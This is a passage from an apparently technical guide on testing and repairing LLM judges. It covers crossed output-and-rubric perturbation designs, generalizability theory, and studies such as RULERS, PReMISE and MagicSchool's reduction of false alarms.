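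The answers themselves never changed, so the experiment tests stability and not the detection of faults. Ba and colleagues used the results to estimate which verdicts need human review, and they don't report whether the effect of order depended on the rubric. Their statistical model would make that easy to calculate. It gives each of the five altered combinations its own shift δ, measured from the original order with the standard rubric. For the strict rubric, the interaction on the model's log-odds scale is

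δ(swapped, strict) − δ(swapped, standard) − δ(original, strict)

If it is zero, the effects of the two changes add together. These shifts are averages over the pairs of answers, so it could also be zero because interactions in opposite directions on different pairs cancel out.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* crossed English and Korean versions of 144 short support dialogues with English and Korean rubrics. Judges from different companies agreed less with each other under the Korean rubrics. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.132 lower for the Korean dialogues and 0.198 lower for the English ones. The study doesn't test the difference between these two drops, and it has no human verdicts, so it can't show which combination was most accurate. Still, a team that measured the effect of a Korean rubric only on Korean dialogues might underestimate it for English ones.

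Liu (2026), in *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, found that a small output change raised one judge's false acceptance rate from 1% to 26% under one request layout but not under another. This is only indirect evidence for crossing output changes with rubric changes, because changing a request's layout is different from changing the wording of its rubric.

Only Hu and colleagues seem to have crossed planted faults with several wordings of the same criterion, and the judges they tested are now old. No published experiment seems to have reversed both the output and the criterion on the same items. We therefore don't know how often current judges show an interaction as large as the one in the shop example.

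Existing tools do little to encourage such tests. MAWILE, the auditing tool by Hassell and colleagues, has 23 built-in operators. One changes the task and the output together by renaming people or things in both, but none changes the rubric and the output together. The simplest way to cross the two is probably to have the judge grade the same altered outputs under each rubric and compare the detection rates.

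### When crossing is worth the cost

A team that will only ever use one rubric wording has little reason to test its faults under another. Crossing is useful when a team is choosing between wordings, expects to revise its rubric, or wants to rely on robustness results that someone else obtained with a different rubric. If one model with two rubrics counts as two evaluators, as in *PReMISE*, a detection rate measured under one rubric can't be assumed to hold under the other.

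Crossing output versions with rubric versions multiplies the number of calls to the judge. With six output versions, four rubric versions, 200 items and three repeats, a full crossed design needs 6 × 4 × 200 × 3 = 14,400 calls. Testing one side at a time needs 9 × 200 × 3 = 5,400 calls, because it uses only nine combinations: the six outputs under the current rubric, and the original output under the three other rubrics.

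The extra 9,000 calls may cost very little if the outputs are short customer replies. The coding transcripts in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, however, averaged about 49,000 tokens. At that length, the full design would process roughly 700 million tokens, compared with 265 million for the separate tests.

Most of those calls are repeats, which the tester needs for flip rates but not for the interaction. With one call per cell and item, the grid takes 4,800 calls. Repeating the original outputs under the current rubric twice more, to get a baseline, adds 400. The total of 5,200 is slightly fewer than the separate tests need with three repeats throughout. The intervals will be somewhat wider, and a single surprising verdict could easily be noise, but the tester will still be able to detect a large interaction from averages over 200 items.

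### Flawed variants in a crossed design

Crossing may also compound the errors in the variants. If 90% of the altered outputs and 90% of the altered rubrics are valid, and the errors are independent, only 81% of the joint cases will have both a valid output and a valid rubric.

In *Inside the Scorer* (2026), a study of essay grading, a model had to damage one quality of an essay while holding the others constant. To damage grammar, it was allowed to change only verb forms, agreement and word order, but in one sentence it also dropped a verb, turning "which is the place" into "which the place".

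A crossed design doesn't need any new text, however, because it reuses the altered outputs and rubrics from the separate tests. The only new work is checking the expected verdict for each combination. When the rubric change is a rewording, flawed outputs also distort the interaction less than they distort a detection rate. If 20% of the degraded copies still deserve to pass, a perfect judge's detection rate falls to 80% under both wordings, so the interaction is correctly zero. If a judge has a true interaction of 42 points and treats those flawed copies the same way under both wordings, the measured interaction would be about 34 points.

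A flawed rubric is more dangerous than a flawed output, because the same mistake affects every output graded with it. If wording B accidentally made the fee optional, the judge would be right to pass the degraded copies, and the interaction of 42 points would come from the wording, not from a weakness in the judge. People can check each version of the rubric carefully when all the outputs share one, but this is much harder on benchmarks like HealthBench, where every conversation has its own criteria.

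### When the expected verdict is unclear

Some combinations have no obvious correct verdict. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* includes a rule that a counselor must ask about a client's situation before giving advice, unless the client has asked for advice. If a client only hints at wanting advice, the exception doesn't literally apply, but the person who wrote the rule may have meant it to. In 36 dialogues with hints like this, the share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92% across the judges. The study doesn't treat either reading as correct, and a tester shouldn't count either verdict as an error.

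More precise criteria reduce the problem. Hu and colleagues asked people which alterations should lower the score for each quality. The answers matched the researchers' own expectations 94.4% of the time when the annotators had a detailed definition of the quality and 76.8% when they had little more than its name. In the main analysis, the researchers classified a cell as one that should or shouldn't change only if people agreed with their expectation. This rule is sensible, but the annotators saw altered versions of only four source texts, so it may not hold for all 1,000.

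To test a rewording, the tester often doesn't need to know whether a degraded reply should pass, because the correct verdict should be the same under two wordings that require the same thing. A large interaction still shows that the choice of wording affects the result. Testing a reversal does require knowing the correct verdict, so the tester should reverse only criteria that every output clearly meets or clearly fails.

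### A smaller crossed design

A tester can keep all nine combinations from the separate tests and add only the joint cells most likely to reveal a problem. In the shop's version below, each filled cell gives the correct overall verdict. The four joint cells are in bold, and a dash marks a combination the tester skips.

| Reply | Current rubric | Criterion 3 moved to the top | Criterion 2 reworded | Criterion 2 reversed |
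|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Bulleted list | Pass | – | – | – |
| Paraphrase | Pass | – | – | – |
| "60 days" | Fail | – | – | – |
| Fee left out | Fail | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Pass** |
| Promise of a refund within two days | Fail | **Fail** | – | – |

The joint cells pair each rubric change with a fault it could plausibly hide. Rewording criterion 2 is most likely to affect whether the judge notices a missing fee, so the tester tries those together. Moving criterion 3 to the top could affect both that criterion and the ones it pushes down, so the tester tries one fault that breaks criterion 3 and one that breaks criterion 2. The last column supplies the double reversal. The false return window appears only under the current rubric because it breaks both criteria 1 and 3, which would make any interaction harder to trace.

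Each joint cell forms a two-by-two table with three cells that the separate tests already include. For the missing fee and the reworded criterion, those three are the original reply under both rubrics and the reply without the fee under the current rubric. Calculating one interaction therefore takes only one extra cell, or 600 calls with three repeats. The whole design has 13 cells and needs 7,800 calls, a little over half as many as the full grid. If the tester sends each request only once, it needs 2,600.

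The tester can't detect an interaction in a cell the design leaves out. A tester who skips the harmless edits under the altered rubrics, for example, won't find out whether a reworded rubric makes the judge reject bulleted lists. If the separate tests already show many false alarms, those cells are worth adding. If a joint cell shows a large interaction, the tester can run the other faults under that rubric to see whether the judge has become worse at detecting faults in general or only at noticing a missing fee.

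## How many items, rubric wordings and judge models a test needs

Comparing two wordings of a rubric shows whether the choice between those two matters, but not how much the scores would vary across other equally reasonable wordings or other judge models. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates this by splitting the variation in the scores into parts due to the outputs, the wordings, the models and their combinations. A tester can then work out how many wordings and models to average over.

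Researchers have long used generalizability theory to study how much examiners and tasks affect exam marks. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) applied it to 120 essays in Chinese, graded by two people and seven language models, in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. The people were more reliable overall than the models, and combining both sets of scores improved reliability. Those models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0, are now old.

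### Shifts in severity and changes in order

Suppose a judge scores three replies from 1 to 5 under three wordings of the same rubric:

| Reply | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Wording B lowers every score by one point compared with wording A. This shift in severity leaves the order of the replies unchanged. Wording C gives the same average score as wording A but reverses the order, because its effect differs from reply to reply. The variation from such differences is called output-by-wording variance.

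If the shop only wants to find its best reply, output-by-wording variance matters, because the shop would choose reply 1 under wording A and reply 3 under wording C. Severity doesn't matter as long as the judge scores every reply under the same wording. If the shop has a pass mark of 4, both matter. Replies 1 and 2 pass under wording A, only reply 1 under wording B, and replies 2 and 3 under wording C.

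Judge models can differ in the same two ways. One may be harsher than another overall, or they may prefer different replies. The remaining variation, called the residual, includes both random changes between identical requests and effects specific to one combination of reply, wording and model. A tester who sends each request only once can't separate the random changes from those effects.

### A worked example

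Suppose the shop has several models score a sample of replies under several wordings, and finds these variances:

- between outputs: 0.50
- output-by-wording: 0.10
- output-by-model: 0.15
- residual: 0.20

The first figure is the signal, meaning how much the replies would differ if the shop could average over every acceptable wording and model. The other three can put replies in the wrong order, and together they make up the relative error. With w wordings, m models and one request per combination,

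relative error = 0.10/w + 0.15/m + 0.20/(w × m)

generalizability coefficient = output variance / (output variance + relative error)

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the squared correlation between the scores the shop gets and those it would get by averaging over every acceptable wording and model. Researchers often treat 0.8 as good enough. With one wording and one model, the coefficient is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.45) = 0.53.

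| Wordings | Models | Requests per reply | Relative error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.225 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.217 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.175 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.092 | 0.85 |

Using two wordings with two models works better than using four wordings with one model, although both take four requests, because adding wordings does not reduce the output-by-model variance. Repeating the same request helps least. Even if the residual were entirely random noise, 12 repeats with one wording and one model would give 0.50/(0.50 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20/12) = 0.65, compared with 0.85 for 12 requests spread over the grid.

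When scores are compared with a pass mark, the tester also has to count differences in severity as error, which gives a figure called the dependability coefficient. If severity has a variance of 0.05 between wordings and 0.10 between models, counting it lowers the figure from 0.53 to 0.45 with one wording and one model, and from 0.85 to 0.78 with four wordings and three models.

The coefficient also depends on what the shop wants to claim. If it will always use the same model, the 0.15 for that model's particular preferences counts as signal instead of error, and the coefficient for four wordings and one model rises from 0.69 to 0.90. The higher figure only means that the shop can reproduce this model's opinions of the replies, including any wrong ones.

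The choice of outputs also affects the coefficient. If the shop tests only good replies, the output variance might fall to 0.10, and the coefficient for one wording and one model would then drop from 0.53 to 0.18, even though the judge's errors hadn't changed. Testers should therefore report the variances as well as the coefficient.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a reliability figure from one judge under one wording can be badly misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten criteria each and gave usable verdicts on 180 answers. Zhu calculated the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which is high when answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no mistakes would have had almost the same coefficient.

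In simulations with the judge's actual error rate of 4.72%, Zhu moved this coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality. To learn about the judge itself, a tester needs either correct verdicts to compare with or scores from more than one rubric wording or judge model.

### Wordings and models in two studies

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through the method with simulated data, so the figures aren't evidence about real judges. Three simulated models rate 120 written requests from language learners five times under each of four wordings. Repeated ratings from the same model and wording agree closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating is only 0.74. Five repeats raise it to 0.78, while using two models with two wordings each raises it to 0.88 with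 four ratings instead of five.

In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had eleven open-weight models read 189 interviews and estimate each person's score on a standard eight-symptom questionnaire. Lin crossed the models with five wordings of the instructions, three answer formats (digits, letters, and letters in reverse order) and two versions of the transcript. The table shows some of the larger sources of variation in the total scores, along with the person-by-wording interaction.

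| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model by answer format | 15.8% |
| Person | 10.5% |
| Person by model | 8.1% |
| Wording | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Person by wording | 0.3% |

The choice of model accounted for almost three times as much variance as lasting differences between the people did. Changing the wording mostly raised or lowered all the scores together and, averaged over the models, hardly changed the order of the people. With one model, one wording and one answer format, the coefficient was 0.37 for ranking people and 0.11 for absolute scores. Using all five wordings raised the ranking coefficient to 0.42, whereas using all eleven models raised it to 0.73.

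A clinic that relied on one of these judges would have good reason to worry about which model it used. But the models were small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and Lin collected their answers without any written reasoning. The larger models ranked people better, so the results may not apply well to the strongest current models.

### Why more items can't remove a judge's preferences

Developers often want to rank whole systems, such as two versions of the shop's assistant, rather than individual replies. To do this, they average each system's scores over many test questions, or items. Adding items reduces the error from an unlucky choice of questions, but not the error from a judge model's bias towards one system's style, because that bias recurs across questions.

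Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, expresses this as an upper limit. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, the coefficient approaches

system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

The number of items doesn't appear in the formula. Anand estimated the limit from about 350,000 scores, using items from three existing benchmarks and a new set chosen to distinguish between systems. The nine judges were six current models, a deliberately weak judge, an old one, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. The table also shows how many judges a developer would need for a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs.

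| Items | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed | Limit, all nine | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 5 | 0.60 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.71 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 1 | 0.79 | 2 |
| New set | 0.93 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

One current judge is enough on two of the four sets. The MT-Bench limit is 0.798 before rounding, so by that estimate no number of items would bring one judge to 0.8, but the limit's 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87. The algebra implies that a limit exists, but its value depends heavily on which judges and systems a study includes. The 42 systems ranged from 2024 models to current ones, and developers usually compare systems that are much closer together. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench.

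Improving the rubric can help as much as adding judges. On MT-Bench, Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 rubric with the benchmark's own prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers. With the same systems, items and judges, the limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. When the judges compared outputs in pairs, the limit rose to 0.99, although that experiment had only 11 systems. Pairwise judging also introduced a position bias. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their output came first, so the developer has to run each pair in both orders.

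### Stable averages and changed verdicts

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found much less variation. Ten models, most of them current, marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, using a supplied correct answer for each question. The researchers tested each model with three prompts of different lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across the 60 combinations, and reducing the reasoning effort made almost no difference.

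This task left less to interpretation than estimating depression from an interview, which probably explains much of the contrast with Lin. The method also favours high accuracy, because the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct, and at least 90% of the combinations agreed on 553 of the 600 answers. A mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as the right answer.

Accuracy stayed steady, but wrongful fails made up a larger share of the judges' errors as the prompt got longer. Leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of a judge's errors that are wrongful passes, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Each prompt produced about 12,000 verdicts, so these percentages imply that wrongful passes fell from about 330 to 249 while wrongful fails rose from about 76 to 226. The longest prompt also told the judge to check the reasoning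 and fail any answer with a critical error, even if the final result looked plausible, which may be why the judges became stricter.

Accuracy and pass rates can stay almost the same because changes in opposite directions cancel, as they did in Yorke's runs. A simple formula gives the full number of changed verdicts:

verdicts changed = difference in number of passes + 2 × (the smaller of the two directions of change)

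Going from the shortest prompt to the longest turned 2.5% of verdicts from pass to fail and 0.6% from fail to pass. In total, 3.1% of verdicts changed, but the pass rate fell by only 1.9 points because the changes partly offset each other. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Verdicts changed much more often among the 47 answers on which the judges disagreed most, where changing the length of the prompt altered 17.5% of verdicts on average and changing the model altered 36.5%.

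Lin used the same formula to separate how many people a judge flags from which people it flags. Lin had reasonably accurate judges each flag the same number of people, so that differences in severity could not explain any disagreement. Pairs of judges still reached different decisions on 18% of people, and about 30% of the people on one judge's list were missing from the other's. A health service could accept this disagreement if it only wanted to know how many people needed help, but it would matter to the people left off the list.

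Average scores can also shift when the outputs stay the same. In a second task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared judges' ratings of toxic language with human ratings on a seven-point scale. Changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of the shift came from a scale running from −3 to 3, perhaps because judges read its midpoint, zero, as "neutral" when it stood for moderate toxicity. With that scale excluded, changing the scale moved the average rating by a mean of only 0.07 points.

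### Interchangeable wordings and planned changes

Generalizability theory treats the wordings in a study as a sample of those the team would accept as equivalent, so any difference in scores between them counts as error. The perturbations in earlier sections are instead planned changes, each with a known correct verdict.

Mixing rewordings with changes in meaning gives misleading results. If the shop included a reversed criterion among its wordings, a judge that applied it correctly would have a large output-by-wording variance and look unreliable, while a judge that ignored the rubric would have none and look excellent. Milder changes cause the same problem. Under one of Lin's five wordings, judges had to treat any symptom the person didn't mention as absent, which lowered the share of people flagged by a median of 27 points. Part of the variance due to wording therefore comes from judges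 following their instructions.

Kishore recommends settling the rubric first, then varying only things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the score descriptions, the role given to the judge and the format of its answer. Two experts should confirm that the versions are equivalent. The wordings shouldn't be too similar, because near-copies would make the judge look more robust than it is.

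Even a well-chosen sample of wordings can't show whether the scores are right. In Kishore's simulated data, every model gives longer answers higher scores under every wording. The coefficient for four wordings and three models is still 0.93, because the method counts a preference shared by all the judges as a real difference between outputs. The average scores also correlate at 0.88 with human ratings. The bias appears only when Kishore checks whether the gap between the judges' scores and the human ratings grows with length. Deliberately lengthening the outputs without improving them would also expose it.

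The shop could combine the two methods by deleting the fee from its replies and measuring the detection rate under each of six equivalent wordings. This extends the interaction calculation in the previous section from two wordings to a sample, and shows whether detection is poor under just one wording or under most of them.

### Choosing the numbers

If a team has settled on one judge model and one rubric wording, and only wants to know how that judge performs, it doesn't need to sample others. It should spend its budget on items, plus enough repeated gradings to measure noise. Sampling wordings and models is worthwhile if the team expects to change them or wants to make a claim that doesn't depend on them.

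Three or four rubric wordings are enough to average scores over, but too few to measure how much scores vary with the wording. Zhu simulated 200 studies of a judge with an average dependability of 0.87, each with 210 outputs and three wordings. The middle 90% of the dependability estimates ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Kishore suggests six to ten wordings, which take little effort to write.

Three judge models seem to give most of the benefit of using several. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three judges with different models cut the average bias by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment, and that adding a fourth or fifth judge helped little more. Part of the reduction came from also varying the prompt and scale. When all three judges used the same prompt and scale, the cuts were 19% for toxicity and 28% for sentiment.

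For ranking systems on a fixed budget, one run per combination is usually best. Anand calculates that, for comparing systems on MT-Bench, 120 requests per system are best used on 30 items and four judges, and 1,080 requests on 108 items and ten judges, with a single run each. A tester who wants to measure flip rates still needs some repeated runs for the baseline.

The number of items needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If the true detection rate is around 80%, the shop needs about 62 faulty replies to estimate it to within 10 percentage points and about 246 to estimate it to within 5. To show that a harmless edit changes fewer than 1% of verdicts, it needs about 300 edited replies with no changed verdicts.

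These counts assume that the items are independent, but many test sets contain several outputs for each question. Zhu's 180 answers, for example, came from only 13 questions, and three of those questions accounted for 46 of the judge's 85 errors, so Zhu calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. If the shop's 246 faulty replies all answered the same few customers, the shop would know its detection rate much less precisely than it would from 246 independent replies.

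## Repairing a judge and testing it again

The tests mainly measure how often the judge's verdict changes when it shouldn't and how often it changes when it should. Together, these two rates suggest what to repair. In the table below, a judge is stable if its verdicts change hardly more often after harmless changes to the output or rubric than when the same request is repeated. It is sensitive if it detects most of the changes that matter and fails few good outputs.

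| Result | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and sensitive | The judge suits this rubric and these outputs | None, but keep the tests for the next change |
| Stable but insensitive | The judge lacks evidence, the rubric has no criterion for the fault, or the judge ignores the rubric | Supply the evidence, then add or sharpen the criterion |
| Sensitive but unstable | Vague criteria, or a preference for certain numbers or positions | Define the borderline cases, then average over several orders or over both directions of the scale |
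| Neither | A weak model, or too much work for one request | Grade the criteria singly, then try a stronger model |

If supplying evidence and adding a criterion don't make the judge more sensitive, it may be ignoring the rubric. Reversing a criterion tests this directly. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes another check, which measures how much of the judge's overall verdict is explained by its verdicts on the separate criteria. The shop's judge, for example, should pass a reply overall only if the reply passes all three criteria, and should always pass it if it does. If the judge often does otherwise, something besides the rubric is affecting its overall verdict. A perfect match is weaker evidence that the judge is following the rubric, because its verdicts on the separate criteria could be wrong.

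When a judge is unstable, the tester should check the repeat baseline first. According to Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), Google issued guidance in October 2026 that large swings between identical requests are a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. That is a sensible first guess, but noise can have other causes. In JudgeSense, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 was far noisier when an agent system sent it the items in batches, even though the wording was the same.

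Some requirements can be checked without a language model. *The Stability Trap* (2026) finds that a judge's verdicts can stay the same while its reasons for them vary, and recommends using ordinary code for whatever it can check reliably. The shop could use a program to enforce a word limit, but it shouldn't use one that only searches for "30 days", because that would pass "We do not take electronics back within 30 days".

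A repair can also make a judge worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that simply having a model write the rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the JudgeBench benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%. A repair that works for one judge may also do little for another. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tried nine ways of reducing bias on five models. One raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant.

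### Turning the rubric into a fixed checklist

RULERS, a method from January 2026, tries to stop the judge from interpreting the rubric afresh for every output. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* describes three stages:

1. A model converts the rubric into a checklist, with 20 items in the experiments, and specifies what evidence each item needs. A program locks the checklist, so that every output faces the same one.
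2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes the text in support. Where an item calls for a quotation, a program checks that the words really appear there.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 outputs that people have scored, converts the results to the human scale.

Each quality, such as an essay's organization, gets a raw score from its own items:

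μ = (sum of the marks) / (2 × number of items)

If five items on organization get 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, then μ = 6/10 = 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

The researchers compared RULERS with four other methods on four datasets, using four judge models. RULERS agreed best with human scores in 14 of the 16 combinations, but the other methods didn't have the third stage. The next table therefore includes direct scoring, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives one score, with and without the same calibration. The judge is GPT-4o-mini, and the figures measure chance-corrected agreement, with large disagreements counting more than small ones.

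| Dataset | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Calibration explains part of the improvement, but RULERS still does much better than calibrated direct scoring on the two sets of essays. On summaries, its advantage is small enough to be noise, and with only 100 human-scored examples instead of 200, calibrated direct scoring did better (0.37 against 0.34).

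To test stability, the researchers reversed the order of the rubric and, separately, paraphrased it. RULERS's agreement with human scores stayed fairly steady across the three versions, while methods that rely more directly on the raw rubric tended to shift more. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test used one judge from 2024 and measured agreement across each whole dataset. That agreement can stay steady while individual scores change, as happened with GPT-4o in the study by Li and colleagues.

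Removing any one stage lowered agreement on all four datasets. The average drop was 0.064 without the final step that matches scores to the human distribution, 0.045 without the locked checklist and 0.030 without the evidence. Many of the individual drops are within the margin of error, so the stages' order of importance is uncertain.

Locking the checklist makes the judge apply the same items every time, even if they are the wrong ones. When the researchers generated checklists three times from the same rubric for summaries, the number of items that needed a quoted sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Each checklist would have been consistent once locked, but different checklists might have produced different scores. A team should read the checklist before locking it, and ideally generate several and compare them on human-scored outputs.

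The checklist can also preserve flaws in the original rubric. A faithful checklist of the shop's three criteria would still pass the reply that gives the fee as $50. The evidence requirement wouldn't help, because the judge could quote the sentence about the $50. RULERS also uses more tokens than direct scoring, about 4,800 for an argumentative essay compared with 1,400.

### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

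PReMISE, published in May 2026, tests how stable a rubric is and how open it is to abuse. To measure stability, Roy and colleagues write five paraphrases of each criterion, have a judge score the same 500 pairs of outputs under each paraphrase, and check whether the scores produce similar rankings. They also measure how closely three judge models agree.

The test of how open a rubric is to abuse uses outputs that may violate the intent of a criterion while appearing to satisfy it. An output counts against the rubric if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model, which doesn't see that score, confirms the violation. The "Verified Fool Rate" is the share of outputs that meet both conditions. The table compares rubrics from six methods, with results averaged over four datasets.

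| Method that produced the rubric | Agreement among judges | Stability under paraphrase | Verified Fool Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 0.70 | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 0.54 | 51.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 0.60 | 46.4% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 0.59 | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 0.59 | 43.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 0.37 | 29.7% |

Judges agreed with one another almost as well under Inverse CAI's rubrics as under AgentEval's, but violations received high scores far more often under Inverse CAI's. Auto-Rubric had the least agreement and the least stability under paraphrase, but also the lowest Verified Fool Rate. A team that chose a rubric by agreement alone would learn little about how well the rubric resists abuse.

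Judges can agree on a wrong verdict because they all apply the same flawed rubric. Under such a rubric, any number of careful judges would pass the shop's $50 reply. Judges can also share mistakes because their models learned from similar data. Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of replies. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4% (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³) and all three are wrong on 0.8%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both figures are 20%, and a unanimous verdict is no more reliable than a single judge's.

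*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose verdicts are highly correlated. But accurate judges also agree with one another, because they all reach the correct verdict. To find out whether judges share mistakes, the tester needs some outputs with known correct verdicts, such as the altered replies from earlier tests.

PReMISE can also repair a rubric. A model receives a criterion, with examples of where the judge succeeded and failed in applying it, and proposes a revision. The revision can, for example, specify when the criterion applies, list what should not earn credit, cap the score when a key requirement is missing, or replace an abstract word with something observable. The system accepts a revision only if it lowers the Verified Fool Rate on a separate development set without reducing agreement among judges by more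 than a chosen amount.

When the researchers allowed no loss of agreement on the development set, the Verified Fool Rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement in the final audit went from 0.531 to 0.519. The rate fell on all four datasets, by 6.5 to 15.9 points. When they tried only to reduce the rate, it fell to 29.9%, but agreement dropped to 0.488. The judge also became less consistent with itself. The share of pairs on which at least one of five repeated verdicts differed from the majority rose from 26.3% to 31.3%.

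The more cautious repair barely changed the judge's accuracy at predicting human preferences between ordinary outputs, which went from 65.0% to 64.9%. A team that validated its rubric only on such outputs would have missed both the weakness and the improvement.

The exact rates are uncertain because a model confirmed the violations. When three people checked its work, the majority agreed with 72.7% of the violations it reported. If that precision held both before and after the repair, the share of these outputs that scored highly while violating the rubric's intent would have fallen from about 34% to about 26%. The repaired rubrics also had 18 criteria instead of 20, so some of the improvement may come from which criteria remained.

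### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem, because its judges flagged too many good outputs. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. Analysts use the flags to decide whether the product needs to change. Over six months the judges reported about 140,000 failures, and a second judge disagreed with 94% of them.

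The team softened many of the rubrics so that only clear, serious failures would count. Under the old rubric for excessive praise, for example, a response failed if it contained three or more phrases of praise close together. As a result, the judge failed helpful feedback that both praised and corrected a student's work. Under the new rubric, a response fails only if the praise is unambiguously excessive and dominates the response, and the number of phrases is only supporting evidence.

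A softer rubric will always reduce flags, and one that passes everything will eliminate them, so the team tested each judge on two sets of invented cases. The first had 2,482 varied responses, most of them acceptable. The second had 570 egregious failures, and a person had confirmed that each was an unmistakable example of the fault a particular judge was meant to catch.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
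| Flags on the 2,482 varied responses | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were correct | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (correct flags as a share of all flags) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Egregious failures caught, by judge | 73.3% to 100% | 100% for all 21 |

The analysts used to read about 167 flags to find one real failure, and now they read about two.

The results don't show how much the softer rubrics contributed, because the team also made two other changes. It switched to a different judge model for some tasks, and it had many of the judges grade a response up to five times and flag it only if every verdict was a fail. The judge that checks whether a chatbot steers students back to their work received none of the three softening edits, yet the share of responses it flagged fell from 1.69% to zero. Nine of the rubrics also gained stricter wording about the most important failures, which may be why the judges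 caught more of the egregious cases after a change intended to make them more lenient.

Requiring unanimous fails is risky without a set of egregious failures to test the judge on. If a judge catches a fault on 95% of requests, and its mistakes are independent, all five of five verdicts will be fails only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Repetition also doesn't correct consistent mistakes, since a judge that misreads a response the same way every time will still raise a false alarm.

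The perfect capture rate is uncertain because each judge had only between 12 and 79 egregious cases. Catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 73.5%, and catching 79 out of 79 with one as low as 95.4%. The cases were also deliberately extreme, so they don't show whether the softer rubrics now let moderate failures through. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 were for malformed or cut-off responses, which are among the easier failures to recognize.

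The team also chose its final settings using the same 2,482 responses on which it reported the improvement, so precision might be lower on new responses. The two precision figures aren't strictly comparable either, because people assessed all 88 of the later flags, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the 4,002 earlier ones. The fall in the number of flags is too large for these problems to explain, but a team that copies the method should add some milder failures and set aside part of its data for the final test.

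### Testing the repair on new data

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) warns that a rubric edit can pass its validation set and still lower the judge's accuracy on other kinds of output. The practical rule is to rerun the output tests after every rubric change, on data not used in the repair.

New data matters because people usually try several repairs and keep the best. Suppose the shop writes ten versions of a criterion, and each really detects 80% of faulty replies. If the shop tests them on 50 faulty replies and the results are independent, the best of the ten will detect about 88% on average, by luck. On 50 new faulty replies, the same version will probably detect close to 80%.

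Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* follows the same principle. It has developers refine the judge's prompt on one dataset until its verdicts consistently match people's, then check that the judge can handle new inputs. If the judge does badly on the new inputs and the developers revise the prompt in response, the next test needs different inputs, because these were used in the repair.

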